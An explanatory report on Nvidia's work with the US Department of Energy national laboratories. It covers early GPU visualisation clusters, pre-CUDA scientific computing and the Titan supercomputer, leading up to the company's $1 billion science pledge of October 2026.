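# Nvidia and the US national laboratories: twenty years of work together and the $1 billion science pledge of October 2026

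## What Nvidia claimed, and what can count as a partnership

Nvidia is a US company that designs graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most of today's AI systems and a large share of scientific simulations. The US national laboratories are 17 research laboratories of the Department of Energy, several of which operate some of the world's fastest supercomputers. On 8 October 2026, at a White House science event in Washington, Nvidia pledged $1 billion over five years to American science. The company also claimed that it had worked with the national laboratories for more than two decades.

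Constantin (2026) reported this claim in *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years*. If it is correct, the work began before October 2006, but the examples Constantin gives are all recent. Nvidia and the Energy Department announced a partnership in 2025, which includes a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, meant to be the department's largest for science. Nvidia also supports seven new systems at Argonne and at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. For nearly all of the twenty years, the only evidence is therefore the phrase "worked with", which could describe selling a few graphics cards or jointly designing a processor.

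### The laboratories, and why they buy supercomputers

The federal government owns the laboratories, but contractors run all except one of them. The University of California has run the laboratory at Berkeley since it was founded, and UT-Battelle, a company formed by the University of Tennessee and the research organisation Battelle, has run Oak Ridge in Tennessee since 2000. Most laboratory scientists therefore work for a contractor, not the government. When a laboratory buys a supercomputer, the contractor normally signs the order, and the government funds the purchase and ends up owning the machine.

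Two parts of the Energy Department matter most for this history. The Office of Science oversees ten laboratories, among them Argonne, Berkeley and Oak Ridge, and pays for basic research in fields such as physics, materials and climate. Both laboratory staff and outside researchers use its large computers. A university team applies for time, reviewers compare the proposals, and the winners run their programs for free if they publish the results. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) oversees nuclear weapons and the three laboratories that design and maintain them: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Other offices of the department oversee the remaining four laboratories.

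Both buy supercomputers to study things that are hard to test in the real world. An Office of Science user might simulate the inside of a fusion reactor before anyone builds it. After the United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, the NNSA's weapons laboratories came to rely on simulation, checked against smaller experiments and old test data, to judge whether ageing warheads would still work. Much of that computing is secret. Nvidia describes Mission, a machine on order for Los Alamos, as a system for classified applications. The NNSA now plans to use AI as well. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists a plan to combine the agency's test records and supercomputers to speed up the approval of new weapons materials.

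### GPUs, precision and the TOP500

An ordinary processor has relatively few powerful cores, each able to follow its own complicated instructions. A GPU has thousands of simple arithmetic units that carry out the same instruction on different numbers at once. Engineers first built such chips to work out the colour of every point on a screen, but many scientific problems also involve repeating the same calculation many times. A weather model divides the atmosphere into millions of boxes and applies the same equations to each. Training an AI system consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which suits the chip even better. However, a program written for ordinary processors gains little from a GPU until somebody reorganises it, which can take years for a large simulation code. Much of the contact between laboratory staff and chip companies comes from this work.

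Engineers measure a supercomputer's speed in arithmetic operations per second. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second, and an exaflop is a million trillion, or 10<sup>18</sup>. If all eight billion people on Earth did one sum every second, they would need about four years to do what an exaflop machine does in one second.

A figure in exaflops means little, though, unless we know how many digits each number has. Double precision uses 64 binary digits (bits) for each number, which keeps about 16 significant decimal digits. The common 16-bit format keeps about three. In that format the next number after 1 is roughly 1.001, so adding 0.0001 to 1 gives 1. A simulation that adds up millions of small changes may lose them all, which is why much physical simulation needs double precision. AI systems tolerate rounding far better, and some AI work now uses 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers.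 On Nvidia's recent chips, 4-bit arithmetic is at least hundreds of times faster than double-precision arithmetic. A company can therefore quote a huge figure in "AI exaflops" for a machine that would reach only a small fraction of it on a physics problem.

The TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers published every June and November, avoids this confusion because every entry runs the same test in double precision. The computer solves a dense system of *n* linear equations in *n* unknowns, which takes about (2/3)*n*³ operations, and the organisers divide that count by the time taken. Solving ten million equations takes about 6.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, so a machine that sustained one exaflop would finish in about eleven minutes.

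The test measures raw arithmetic speed, but many real simulations spend most of their time fetching numbers from memory. The leading machines usually reach a few per cent of their theoretical speed, or less, on a companion test built to imitate such simulations. Owners also decide whether to submit a result, so the list omits most of the cloud companies' big AI clusters and some secret government machines. It identifies the chips in a machine, but not who paid to develop them or whether the laboratory had any part in the design.

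### The Genesis Mission

Nvidia's newest dealings with the laboratories mostly fall under the Genesis Mission, a US programme on AI for science that President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the order made the Energy Secretary responsible for joining the laboratories' researchers, computers and data into one research system. The Energy Department was also to build a "closed-loop" platform for experiments, in which AI proposes a test, a laboratory carries it out, and the result feeds back into the AI. Converge Digest's *The Genesis Mission* noted at the time that the order set no budget and identified no source of funds.

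In July 2026, the White House announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments. By then, more than 15 agencies had joined what had started as an Energy Department programme, and they were to supply datasets and research facilities as well as awards. On 8 October, the day of Nvidia's pledge, the department added 12 second-phase awards worth $159 million and six first-phase projects. These brought the first year's total to 297 projects, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). (By October, officials were writing "Super Intelligence" for much of what they had called AI in July.) Laboratories lead only some of the new projects. Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory near Chicago, leads one on chips for extreme environments, and Berkeley leads one on particle accelerators, while universities and a private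 fusion company lead others. Constantin reported that Nvidia collaborates on several of the second-phase awards.

The White House package announced the same day came to more than $6 billion, with contributions from federal agencies, universities, philanthropists and companies (Edwards, 2026, *White House Announces Over $6B in Science Initiatives*). Nvidia's $1 billion is part of $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits from 11 companies. In early December, EconoTimes reported more than 5,000 proposals from researchers (*Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects*, 2026), which Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, called the largest response in its history.

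### Six relationships behind one word

Officials and companies use "partner" for almost everyone in this programme. Nvidia calls itself a private industry partner in the Genesis Mission. For one set of awards, totalling $293 million, large teams could not apply without a private-sector partner, as Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*. Knowing who paid, who owned the results, and what each side had to deliver helps show what a company did. The table gives the usual terms of six relationships that differ on these points, though individual contracts vary.

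| Relationship | Who pays | Who owns the result | What each side must deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of a machine | The government, through the laboratory's contractor | The government | Supplier: a machine that passes agreed tests. Laboratory: payment, a building and power |
| Government-paid research | The government, often with a share from the company | Usually the company; the government gets a licence | Company: designs, prototypes or reports. Government: money |
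| Co-design | Each side pays its own staff, unless a research or purchase contract covers them | The company keeps its chip designs, the laboratory its scientific software | Company: engineers and early design details. Laboratory: scientists and sample programs |
| Machine with shared public and private funding | Both | Whatever the contract provides | Company: capital or equipment. Government: typically a site and researchers. The two divide the computing time |
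| Memorandum of understanding | Nobody, under the memorandum itself | Nothing to own until a further agreement | Usually nothing that a court would enforce |
| In-kind pledge | The company, in goods or services | The company keeps its equipment; researchers generally keep their findings | Company: the promised computing time, tools or staff. Researchers: usually an application |

When a laboratory buys a system built on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia is often not the seller. A computer manufacturer bids for the contract, buys the chips from Nvidia and assembles the system. At Los Alamos, for example, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) is building Mission and a second machine, Vision, on Nvidia's technology, as NNSA (2026) announced. In such cases, the laboratory's purchase contract may be with the manufacturer alone.

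Government-paid research is the relationship in which public money can shape a product the company later sells to everyone. By law, the Energy Department can claim inventions that a large company makes with department money. It often waives this claim if the company pays part of the cost, but keeps a licence to use the inventions for government purposes. In a narrower version, called non-recurring engineering, the buyer of a particular machine pays once for development work, such as a faster link between chips or a missing piece of software, so that the product meets the buyer's needs.

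Co-design means that joint teams of supplier and laboratory staff design the hardware and the scientific software together. The laboratory might reduce a weapons or climate code to a short program with the same pattern of calculation. The company's engineers run it on a simulated chip, see where it stalls, and change the chip or advise the scientists to change the code. Influence is hard to prove from outside because companies share their plans under confidentiality agreements and rarely disclose which customer asked for what. The best evidence is a specific feature of the chip or code that one side changed at the other's request. The NNSA's use of "codesign" in the headline of its announcement of Mission and Vision is weaker evidence.

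Shared funding is the newest of the six kinds of partnership in this history. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* describes a model of "shared investments and shared computing power between government and industry". According to FedScoop, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the department had 17 laboratories, plenty of land and excellent scientists, and wanted a deal that was "a win for you and a win for us". The public benefit of such a deal depends on how the two sides divide the machine's time, which the word "shared" does not specify.

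A memorandum of understanding records what two organisations hope to do. It can be useful because it gives staff on both sides permission to start talking, and it sometimes leads to a binding research contract. But counting memoranda can easily overstate the number of partnerships. In December 2025, the Energy Department reached agreements with 24 organisations. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* called them "research partnerships", but that label doesn't show what any of the 24 had to do.

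The value of an in-kind pledge depends on the price used to calculate it. Microsoft's $60 million for the Genesis Mission consists of $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years and $20 million in engineering and other support, according to Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*. A company normally values such credits itself. Suppose it charges customers $4 for an hour on a GPU and spends $1.50 to provide it. Credits with a stated value of $40 million would then cost it $15 million, or less if the chips would otherwise have stood idle. A researcher who would have paid full price still receives $40 million worth of computing, but the company gives up only what it spends to provide it.

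### Is a winning bidder a partner?

The most common case is also the hardest to classify. A laboratory publishes its requirements for a new supercomputer, several companies bid, and one wins. By the terms in the table this is a sale, and there is a good reason to call it only that, because public purchasing rules exist to keep buyer and bidder at arm's length so that the laboratory can choose a rival next time. The Energy Department does choose rivals. FedScoop noted that the day before the department announced the Argonne machines with Nvidia, it had announced two for Oak Ridge with HPE and Nvidia's competitor AMD, and had called those partnerships too.

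Still, a supercomputer is an unusual purchase. The laboratory often signs the contract years before delivery, for chips that do not yet exist, and its scientists must start rewriting their programs long before they can run them on the finished machine. If the chips arrive late or run slowly, the laboratory loses research time that a refund cannot restore. Buyer and seller depend on each other more than they do in most purchases, and laboratory staff who have spent years in weekly calls with a supplier's engineers may reasonably feel that "customer" understates the relationship.

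The dependence is real, but it does not make every sale a partnership. A contract award is evidence only of a sale unless the company agreed to do more than deliver the specified machine, or the laboratory agreed to do more than pay for it and house it. That additional commitment can be described more specifically as paid research, co-design or shared funding. The same supplier can have several of these relationships at once, and it can be a partner on one machine but only a vendor on another.

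Nvidia's claim, as Constantin reported it, requires much less than this. The company has "worked with" the laboratories for more than two decades if one of them bought Nvidia graphics chips before October 2006 and the dealings continued. Two decades of partnership would require paid research, co-design or shared funding that began equally long ago.

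## Graphics clusters and the first scientific uses of GPUs, before 2010

Nvidia announced CUDA, which lets programmers use its chips for general calculation, in November 2006. That was about a month short of twenty years before the October 2026 pledge, so the claim of two decades of collaboration that Constantin reported must rest on earlier work, from when Nvidia's chips were mainly for drawing pictures.

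Livermore researchers were running calculations on Nvidia chips by 2004, and in March 2005 Sandia had more than 260 Nvidia graphics boards in its clusters. Sandia staff also counted Nvidia among the partners in their graphics work of the previous six years or so. Nvidia has therefore worked with the laboratories for more than two decades, since at least 2004 and possibly since around 1999. However, none of these records includes a contract or other formal agreement between Nvidia and a laboratory, so a *partnership* of that length is harder to establish.

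### Turning a simulation into a picture

The weapons laboratories needed graphics hardware because their simulations produced more numbers than anyone could read. Most of these simulations came from the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI), the Energy Department's weapons simulation programme, set up in the mid-1990s. In *Delivering Insight*, a history commissioned by Livermore, Larzelere (2009) recalls offices overflowing with printouts as late as the early 1990s. Scientists could still work from tables and simple plots then, but ASCI expected single datasets of several terabytes.

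A visualisation system handled such a dataset in three steps. Software first extracted a surface, such as all the points in an explosion that had the same temperature, and stored it as a mesh of triangles, which took up much less space than the original data. The system then rendered the surface, working out the colour of every pixel from a given viewpoint. Finally, it sent the image to a desktop monitor or a wall of projectors. Sandia's wall was 12 metres wide and used 48 projectors. To turn the surface around or move through it, a scientist needed new images many times a second, as a video game player does.

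In the late 1990s, the laboratories used specialised graphics machines from Silicon Graphics (SGI), which had a virtual monopoly, according to Larzelere. Los Alamos National Laboratory had four of the company's InfiniteReality graphics units in 1998. The machines worked well, but they were very expensive and ran only SGI's own operating system. They could also use only a few graphics units in parallel, which caused bottlenecks with the largest datasets.

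Meanwhile, the PC games market was funding rapid improvements in cheap graphics cards. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *From Seeing to Understanding* (2004), gaming chips that cost $300 to $400 gave ten times the performance of the cards in its older machines at a fifth of the cost. Livermore's first cluster with gaming cards went online in 2002. It had 64 nodes running Linux, each with two ordinary processors and a graphics card. The laboratory found that the cluster made animations of a billion atoms in about a tenth of the time the specialised machines needed, and at a fifth of the cost. Staff could also expand it by adding nodes.

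One card could not hold a whole ASCI dataset, so the cluster had to divide the work. In sort-last rendering, each computer draws its own part of the data as a full-size image and records the distance to the surface at each pixel. Software then compares the images pixel by pixel and keeps the colour of the nearest surface. In *Scalable rendering on PC clusters*, Wylie, Pavlakos and colleagues used this method at Sandia in 2001 to draw 300 million triangles a second with 64 commodity cards.

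### When Nvidia appears

The earliest trace of Nvidia in this work is at Stanford University, where researchers in 2000 compared the drawing speed of SGI's InfiniteReality with that of the GeForce 256, an Nvidia card for gamers. The weapons programme was supporting the Stanford project, which included building a cluster of 32 PCs with commodity graphics cards. The laboratories were buying similar hardware by then, but the cards may not have been Nvidia's, because its rival ATI also sold suitable ones.

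*Red Storm Data Analysis and Visualization Environment*, a 2005 paper by Pavlakos and White, lists a dozen partners in Sandia's visualisation work over "a half-dozen years or so". Nvidia is included for developing and optimising its Linux drivers, the software through which the operating system controls a graphics card. The laboratories' clusters ran Linux rather than the Windows most gamers used, so a fast card was of little use in them without a good Linux driver. The paper gives one rough period for all the partners, so Nvidia's part could have begun at any time between about 1999 and 2005. It does not mention who paid for the work.

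Livermore's staff similarly helped a graphics card manufacturer, which the laboratory did not name, to write a driver that let the company's GPUs work together under Linux. In both cases the joint work was on software and did not extend to co-designing the chip. According to Livermore's 2004 article, its computer scientists were used to working closely with manufacturers on new machines, but were "largely spectators" in the gaming-hardware industry.

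The best-documented event is a joint announcement by Sandia, Nvidia and the software company Kitware in March 2005. Kitware's *Sandia National Labs Achieves Breakthrough Performance Using NVIDIA(R) Technology For Scientific Visualization* (2005) describes a test on 128 Dell workstations, each with an Nvidia Quadro FX 3400 board. The workstations drew a surface of 473 million triangles, from a Livermore simulation of turbulent mixing, at more than 1.5 billion triangles a second, or three to four complete images a second.

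Pavlakos and White recalled that about five years earlier, a single SGI graphics unit had taken six to ten minutes to draw one image of the same data. The new system was therefore more than a thousand times faster, but it used 128 cards. Each card was roughly 8 to 14 times as fast as the SGI unit, close to Livermore's estimate of ten.

The joint press release is good evidence of contact, but an ordinary sale could also have produced one, and the boards were in another company's workstations. Larzelere's chapter on visualisation describes contracts with the software company CEI and with IBM, the latter for a very sharp display, but mentions none with Nvidia. The driver work is therefore the best candidate before October 2006 for something more than a sale. We don't have its terms, so we can't tell whether it was paid research or a supplier helping a promising customer.

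### Calculation disguised as drawing

By 2004, some Livermore researchers were using graphics chips for work other than graphics. Their GAIA project tested whether cheap gaming hardware could process images, speech and text for intelligence agencies and the military. Meredith, Bremer and colleagues report in *The GAIA Project* that they worked mainly with Nvidia chips and wrote their programs in Cg, Nvidia's language for graphics effects, and Brook, a Stanford language meant to make general calculation on GPUs easier.

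These chips could run a short program once for every pixel, to decide its colour. A colour is only a few numbers, though, so the program could just as well calculate something else. Suppose a scientist wants to know how heat spreads across a metal plate, and divides the plate into 1,000 × 1,000 squares. In each time step, the new temperature of a square is

*T*<sub>new</sub> = *T* + *k*(*T*<sub>left</sub> + *T*<sub>right</sub> + *T*<sub>above</sub> + *T*<sub>below</sub> − 4*T*),

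where *k* depends on the metal, the size of the squares and the length of the step. Before CUDA, the scientist had to do roughly the following:

1. Store the million temperatures as a texture, the kind of image that a game pastes onto a wall or a face.
2. Write the formula as a pixel program, which looks up five points in the texture and returns the answer as a "colour".
3. Tell the graphics library to draw a rectangle of exactly 1,000 × 1,000 pixels, in an image that never appears on a screen.
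4. Let the GPU run the program for every pixel. The finished image contains the new temperatures.
5. Use that image as the texture for the next time step, or copy it back to the main processor.

This works well for heat because each square needs only the old temperatures. Other calculations were much harder because the programmer could not control the order in which the GPU handled the pixels, as Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory explained in an article on GAIA. No pixel could depend on another's result, and no two could write to the same place in memory. Even adding up a list of numbers was awkward. One way was to repeatedly draw an image half as wide and half as high, with each pixel the sum of four pixels in the previous image. Adding up an image of 1,024 × 1,024 numbers this way takes ten drawings.

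The chips also had no double-precision arithmetic. The GAIA team imitated it by storing each value as two single-precision numbers, an approximation and its error. This gave almost as many digits as true double precision, but the range of possible values was still that of single precision. In the team's tests on image filtering, the method made the calculation only 1.3 to 1.5 times slower. Filtering probably spends much of its time fetching data, so the slowdown could be larger in a program that does more arithmetic.

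### What the speed-ups were measured against

Bremer, Johnson and colleagues reported the project's results in *Application Kernels on Graphics Processing Units* in September 2005. An image filter ran 194 times faster on Nvidia's GeForce 7800 than on a 2.4 GHz Pentium 4, while singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, ran only four times faster. One stage of speech recognition took 21.15 seconds on an AMD Opteron processor and 1.28 seconds on the GPU, making it about 16.5 times faster. The GPU time includes 0.4 seconds for copying the data to the card, a step that is easy to leave out of such comparisons.

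The team also tested Smith–Waterman, a method for finding similar stretches in two sequences, such as proteins. They compared one sequence of 4,096 characters with a database of about 110 million. The job took 15 hours and 18 minutes on a 2 GHz Opteron and 41 minutes on the GeForce 7800, which was about 22 times faster.

Much of the 22-fold gain probably came from comparing the GPU with a slow Opteron program. Smith–Waterman fills in a table with one cell for every pair of characters, which here comes to about 450 billion cells. The Opteron therefore filled some 8 million cells a second, or one every 240 clock cycles. Each cell needs little more than a few additions and comparisons, so a well-tuned program should have been much faster. *GPU Accelerated Smith-Waterman*, another Livermore paper on the method, by Liu, Huang and colleagues, described its GPU version only as "competitive with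 current optimized software packages".

GAIA shows that a national laboratory was doing scientific computing on Nvidia chips two years before CUDA. But Livermore named only universities as collaborators: Stanford, Berkeley, Davis and Mississippi State. On this evidence, Nvidia's role was limited to making the cards and the Cg language.

### What CUDA changed

Nvidia presented CUDA at the November 2006 supercomputing conference in Tampa, Florida. Route Fifty's *Graphic content* (2006) called the use of graphics cards to speed up other applications "the buzz" of the show. AMD, which had just bought ATI, also announced a GPU-based processor for general calculation at the conference.

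With CUDA, a scientist no longer has to set up the heat calculation as a picture, with textures, a rectangle and an invisible image. The scientist reserves memory on the GPU, copies the temperatures into it as an ordinary list, and writes the formula as a function in a slightly extended version of C, a common programming language. The scientist then starts a million copies of the function, called threads, and each thread uses its own number to work out which square to update.

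CUDA also removed some of the old restrictions. A thread could write to any position in the GPU memory reserved for the program. Threads in the same group could exchange results through a small, fast memory and wait for one another. This made adding up numbers much easier. If each group of 256 threads adds 256 numbers, about a million numbers are reduced to 4,096, then to 16 and then to one, in three rounds instead of ten.

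Data still had to travel to and from the card over a relatively slow connection, and scientists still had to reorganise their existing programs. The first CUDA chips also lacked double precision, which Nvidia added only in 2008.

CUDA is indirectly linked to the laboratories through Ian Buck, one of the Stanford researchers on the graphics cluster that the weapons programme supported. He went on to create Brook and later led the development of CUDA at Nvidia. The Energy Department therefore helped to fund, through a university, some of the research in which CUDA's main developer learned to use GPUs, but that does not make CUDA a joint design with the laboratories.

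### Eureka at Argonne

In July 2008, Argonne ordered a large cluster called Eureka. Its chips could run CUDA, but it was mainly to analyse and display results from Intrepid, an IBM supercomputer then the third fastest in the world. Argonne National Laboratory's *Installation of leading-edge data analytics, visualization set for world's fastest open science* (2008) called Eureka the world's largest installation of Nvidia's Quadro Plex S4, a box of GPUs that sits outside the server. The contract went to GraphStream, a Californian company, so Nvidia supplied the seller rather than Argonne directly.

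insideHPC's *Argonne's vis upgrade* (2008) gave the size of the order as 104 servers and 208 GPUs. The ALCF's *Eureka / Gadzooks Guide*, from the Argonne facility that ran the cluster, lists 200 GPUs in Eureka and eight in a small test system, which accounts for the difference. It puts Eureka's peak speed at more than 111 teraflops (trillion operations per second), "mostly single precision". Only the ordinary processors could do double-precision arithmetic, and from their specifications they contributed about six teraflops. Eureka was therefore a powerful machine for making images but a modest one for most physics, unlike the large GPU machine for simulation that Oak Ridge was planning by late 2009.

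## Titan at Oak Ridge: buying a supercomputer built on Nvidia chips

Oak Ridge announced plans for a supercomputer based on Fermi, Nvidia's next generation of GPUs, at Nvidia's GPU Technology Conference on 30 September 2009. Jeff Nichols, who headed computing at the laboratory, made the announcement on stage with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The new machine was to be ten times as powerful as the fastest of the day. Nichols also proposed to reach exascale computing within ten years, according to the press release reprinted in PC Perspective's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Looks to NVIDIA "Fermi" Architecture For New Supercomputer* (2009).

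This was ambitious for a laboratory that had hardly used GPUs. In *TITAN Application Readiness at ORNL*, Joubert (2013) told the machine's first users that only "scattered individuals" at Oak Ridge knew much about GPUs when planning began. By December 2009, a rumour was circulating that the laboratory had dropped Fermi, which was running late (PC Perspective's *Has NVIDIA lost its big HPC win with Oak Ridge Labs* (2009)). Oak Ridge eventually installed only 960 Fermi chips, as a temporary measure. The finished machine, Titan, used the next generation, Kepler.

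### Roadrunner, an earlier machine with accelerators

An accelerator is a chip, such as a GPU, that takes over the heavy arithmetic from an ordinary processor. The first big accelerator machine at a national laboratory, Los Alamos's Roadrunner, used IBM accelerators rather than GPUs. It paired AMD processors with IBM's PowerXCell 8i, a relative of the chip in Sony's PlayStation 3. Roadrunner was the world's first petaflop supercomputer when it took first place on the TOP500 list in June 2008, according to TOP500 (2009). *Accelerated Application Development* (Joubert, Archibald and colleagues, 2015), a paper by staff from Oak Ridge, Cray and Nvidia, describes both Roadrunner and Titan as pioneering.

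Other countries had also built supercomputers with GPUs before Oak Ridge did. TOP500's *November 2009* (2009) ranked China's Tianhe-1, which used AMD's GPUs, fifth. Its successor, Tianhe-1A, used Nvidia's and ranked first a year later.

### The order

In October 2011, Oak Ridge gave the contract to Cray, the Seattle company that had built Jaguar, the laboratory's existing supercomputer. Cray valued the contract at more than $97 million, AFP reported in *'Jaguar' supercomputer gaining speed* (2011). The Energy Department's Office of Science paid for the upgrade. Cray's design used processors from AMD and GPUs from Nvidia. This was a sale as the earlier table defines it, with Nvidia as Cray's supplier.

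The number of Nvidia chips was still open. OLCF's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Awards Contract to Cray for 'Titan' Supercomputer* (2011), from the computing facility that ran the machine, gave a range of 7,000 to 18,000. The final number was 18,688, one for every node. (Some reports gave 261,632, but that figure counts the 14 processing blocks inside each chip.)

Titan was an upgrade of Jaguar. Cray kept the 200 cabinets and their cables but replaced the circuit boards. To let scientists keep working, engineers split Jaguar in two and upgraded 96 cabinets while the other 104 stayed in service (Bland, Wells and colleagues, 2012, *Titan: Early Experience with the Cray XK6*). They finished this phase in February 2012 and added the Kepler K20X chips later that year.

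In November 2012, Titan took first place in the TOP500 ranking with 17.59 petaflops, ahead of Livermore's Sequoia, an IBM machine without accelerators, at 16.32 (TOP500's *Highlights* (2012)). Titan's theoretical peak, about 27 petaflops, was much higher than Sequoia's, but The Register (2012) reported that Titan reached 65% of its peak on the ranking's test, against 81% for Sequoia.

### How a mixed node divides a calculation

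Each node had one 16-core AMD Opteron processor and one K20X. The Opteron's peak double-precision speed was 140.8 gigaflops (billion operations per second). The K20X's was 1,311 gigaflops, according to *Parallel Accelerated Custom Correlation Coefficient Calculations for Genomics Applications* (2017), a later paper on research using Titan. The GPU therefore provided about 90% of the node's peak speed, which agrees with Nvidia's claim, reported by eWeek, that its chips delivered 90% of Titan's performance.

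The Opteron had to direct the work. Bronson Messer, an Oak Ridge scientist, said of GPUs in *Preparing users for Titan* that "you can't ask them to make a decision". This exaggerates slightly, because a GPU can follow an instruction such as "if the cell is burning, do this, otherwise do that". But it handles numbers in groups of 32 that share each instruction. If only some cells in a group are burning, the GPU has to run both branches in turn, and part of the group sits idle each time.

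S3D, a program that simulates burning fuel, shows how the two chips worked together. It divides the space inside an engine into blocks and assigns some to each node. The processor copies the main data to the GPU's memory, where it stays. At each time step, the GPU calculates the flow and chemistry in every cell, then sends back only the values at the edges of each block. The processor exchanges these with neighbouring nodes and passes the new edge values to the GPU for the next step.

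The data stayed on the GPU because the connection between the CPU and GPU was slow. It carried 8 gigabytes a second, whereas the GPU could read its own memory at 250 gigabytes a second. Filling the K20X's 6 gigabytes of memory took about three quarters of a second. In that time, the chip could have done almost a trillion calculations. A program that kept moving data back and forth could easily run slower with the GPU than without it.

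### Electricity

Until the mid-2000s, chipmakers could make transistors smaller and faster without increasing the power used by a given area of chip. When that stopped, electricity became one of the main limits on supercomputers. GPUs were attractive because they apply each instruction to many numbers at once, so a smaller share of their power goes to handling instructions than in a CPU.

In November 2009, Jaguar reached 1.759 petaflops and drew 6.95 megawatts, according to TOP500 (2009), or 253 megaflops (million operations per second) per watt. A machine ten times as fast with the same chips would have needed about 70 megawatts. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, running it continuously would cost about $37 million a year, more than a third of the price of the Titan contract. Titan was ten times as fast as Jaguar but drew only 8.21 megawatts, which would cost about $4.3 million a year. It achieved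 2,143 megaflops per watt, 8.5 times as many as Jaguar.

However, the GPUs account for only part of this improvement, because Titan's chips were also about three years newer. IBM's Sequoia achieved just over 2,000 megaflops per watt without accelerators by using a very large number of slow, low-power processor cores. Titan's advantage over the best alternative was therefore only about 5% on this test.

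Comparing Titan's performance with and without its GPUs is more informative. Oak Ridge reported running the same simulation of magnetism in iron both ways on 18,561 nodes, in slides published by ORAU (2015), a university consortium. With the GPUs, the simulation finished 8.6 times faster and used 3,500 kilowatt-hours instead of 25,700. The typical saving was probably smaller, because the program, WL-LSMS, consists almost entirely of the matrix arithmetic that GPUs do best, and the unused GPUs presumably drew some power during the slower run.

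### Why programs had to be rewritten

Suppose a program takes 100 minutes on an ordinary processor, and a GPU can do 80 minutes of that work ten times faster. The 80 minutes become 8, but the other 20 stay as they were. The whole program now takes 28 minutes, so it is about 3.6 times faster, not ten. The general formula is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

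Here *p* is the share of the original running time that moves to the GPU, and *s* is how many times faster the GPU does that part. With *p* = 0.8 and *s* = 10, the speed-up is 1/0.28, or about 3.6. Even an infinitely fast GPU would make this program only five times faster. Programmers would gain more by moving more of the work to the GPU. With *p* = 0.95 and *s* still 10, the speed-up is 6.9.

Denovo, which simulates neutrons in a nuclear reactor, sped up almost exactly as the formula predicts. In a test on 896 nodes, the GPUs made its main calculation 2.5 times faster, cutting the time from 1,590 seconds to 645. The whole program ran only twice as fast, going from 1,903 seconds to 961, because the rest of the work took about 315 seconds in both cases.

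Oak Ridge wanted working software ready when Titan arrived, so it began preparing programs more than two years earlier. Staff worked with Cray and Nvidia to set up the Center for Accelerated Application Readiness, according to OLCF's *Staff Report Successes, Lessons from Titan Era Early Applications* (2016). They chose six programs from about 50 candidates to cover a range of sciences and types of calculation.

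The amount of rewriting depended largely on how much of a program's computation was concentrated in a few routines. WL-LSMS did more than 95% of its arithmetic in standard matrix operations, so its team could use an existing GPU library for these. CAM-SE, an atmosphere model with hundreds of thousands of lines of code, originally spread its running time over many routines. The planned simulations added 106 chemical substances, which made the task easier because simulating their movement through the atmosphere became the most time-consuming part. The team moved that part to the GPU.

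Adapting each program took roughly two person-years. Joubert and colleagues estimated that developers spent 70–80% of their time reorganising code so that more calculations could run at once and less data had to be moved. The reorganised code also ran faster on machines without GPUs. On Jaguar's old processors, S3D and Denovo became twice as fast, and CAM-SE became 1.7 times as fast.

### The dispute over speed-ups

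By then, some researchers were reporting enormous gains from GPUs. Pennycook, Hammond and colleagues, of the universities of Warwick and Oxford, called claims of more than 30,000-fold improvements misleading. A common objection was that such studies compared a carefully tuned GPU program with an untuned program on a conventional processor. Livermore's 22-fold gain in comparing protein sequences, described earlier, probably had this problem.

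In *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2010) tested the objection on 14 common calculations. They used an Intel Core i7 processor and Nvidia's GTX 280, and tuned most of the programs separately for each chip. The GPU was 2.5 times faster on average. It was almost 15 times faster at detecting collisions between objects, but slower at sorting. Leaving out the time to copy data to the GPU made these figures more favorable to Nvidia.

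All the authors worked for Intel, Nvidia's competitor. In a reply reposted in DV Hardware's *Intel: GPUs are only up to 14 times faster than CPUs*, Nvidia pointed out that the GTX 280 was from its previous generation of chips, and said it believed Intel had run the GPU programs without optimising them. The chip's age matters a lot for physics, because the GTX 280 could do only 78 gigaflops in double precision, while the Fermi chips that Oak Ridge later installed could do 665. The complaint about optimisation is less convincing, because Lee and colleagues described their tuning in detail and used the best available GPU programs for several calculations.

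Vuduc, Chandramowlishwaran and colleagues at Georgia Tech, partly funded by Intel, reached a similar conclusion in *On the Limits of GPU Acceleration*. In their most striking example, two GPUs calculated the forces between many particles about 60 times faster than an untuned program on a single processor core. But when the group tuned the processor version and used all eight cores of a two-processor computer, it came within about 10% of the two GPUs' speed. Across three types of irregular calculation, adding a GPU improved performance about as much as adding one or two processors. The group had not tested Fermi and acknowledged that it could change the results.

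### Oak Ridge's own results

Oak Ridge mostly avoided this problem. Bland and colleagues used the rewritten program on both sides of each comparison, so improvements that also helped the processor did not inflate the GPU's advantage. They compared a node containing a GPU with the same node without one, and with a Cray XE6 node, which had two Opterons. The XE6 comparison is more useful for judging the purchase, since a second processor was the obvious alternative to a GPU. The table shows their results with Fermi chips and the later results that Joubert and colleagues published for the finished Titan.

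| Program | Subject | Fermi node vs one processor | Fermi node vs two processors | Finished Titan node vs two processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3D | Combustion | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Denovo (main calculation in the last column) | Nuclear reactors | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| LAMMPS | Molecules | 6.5 | 3.2 | 7.4 |
| WL-LSMS | Magnetism | 3.1 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| CAM-SE | Atmosphere | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.8 (estimate) |

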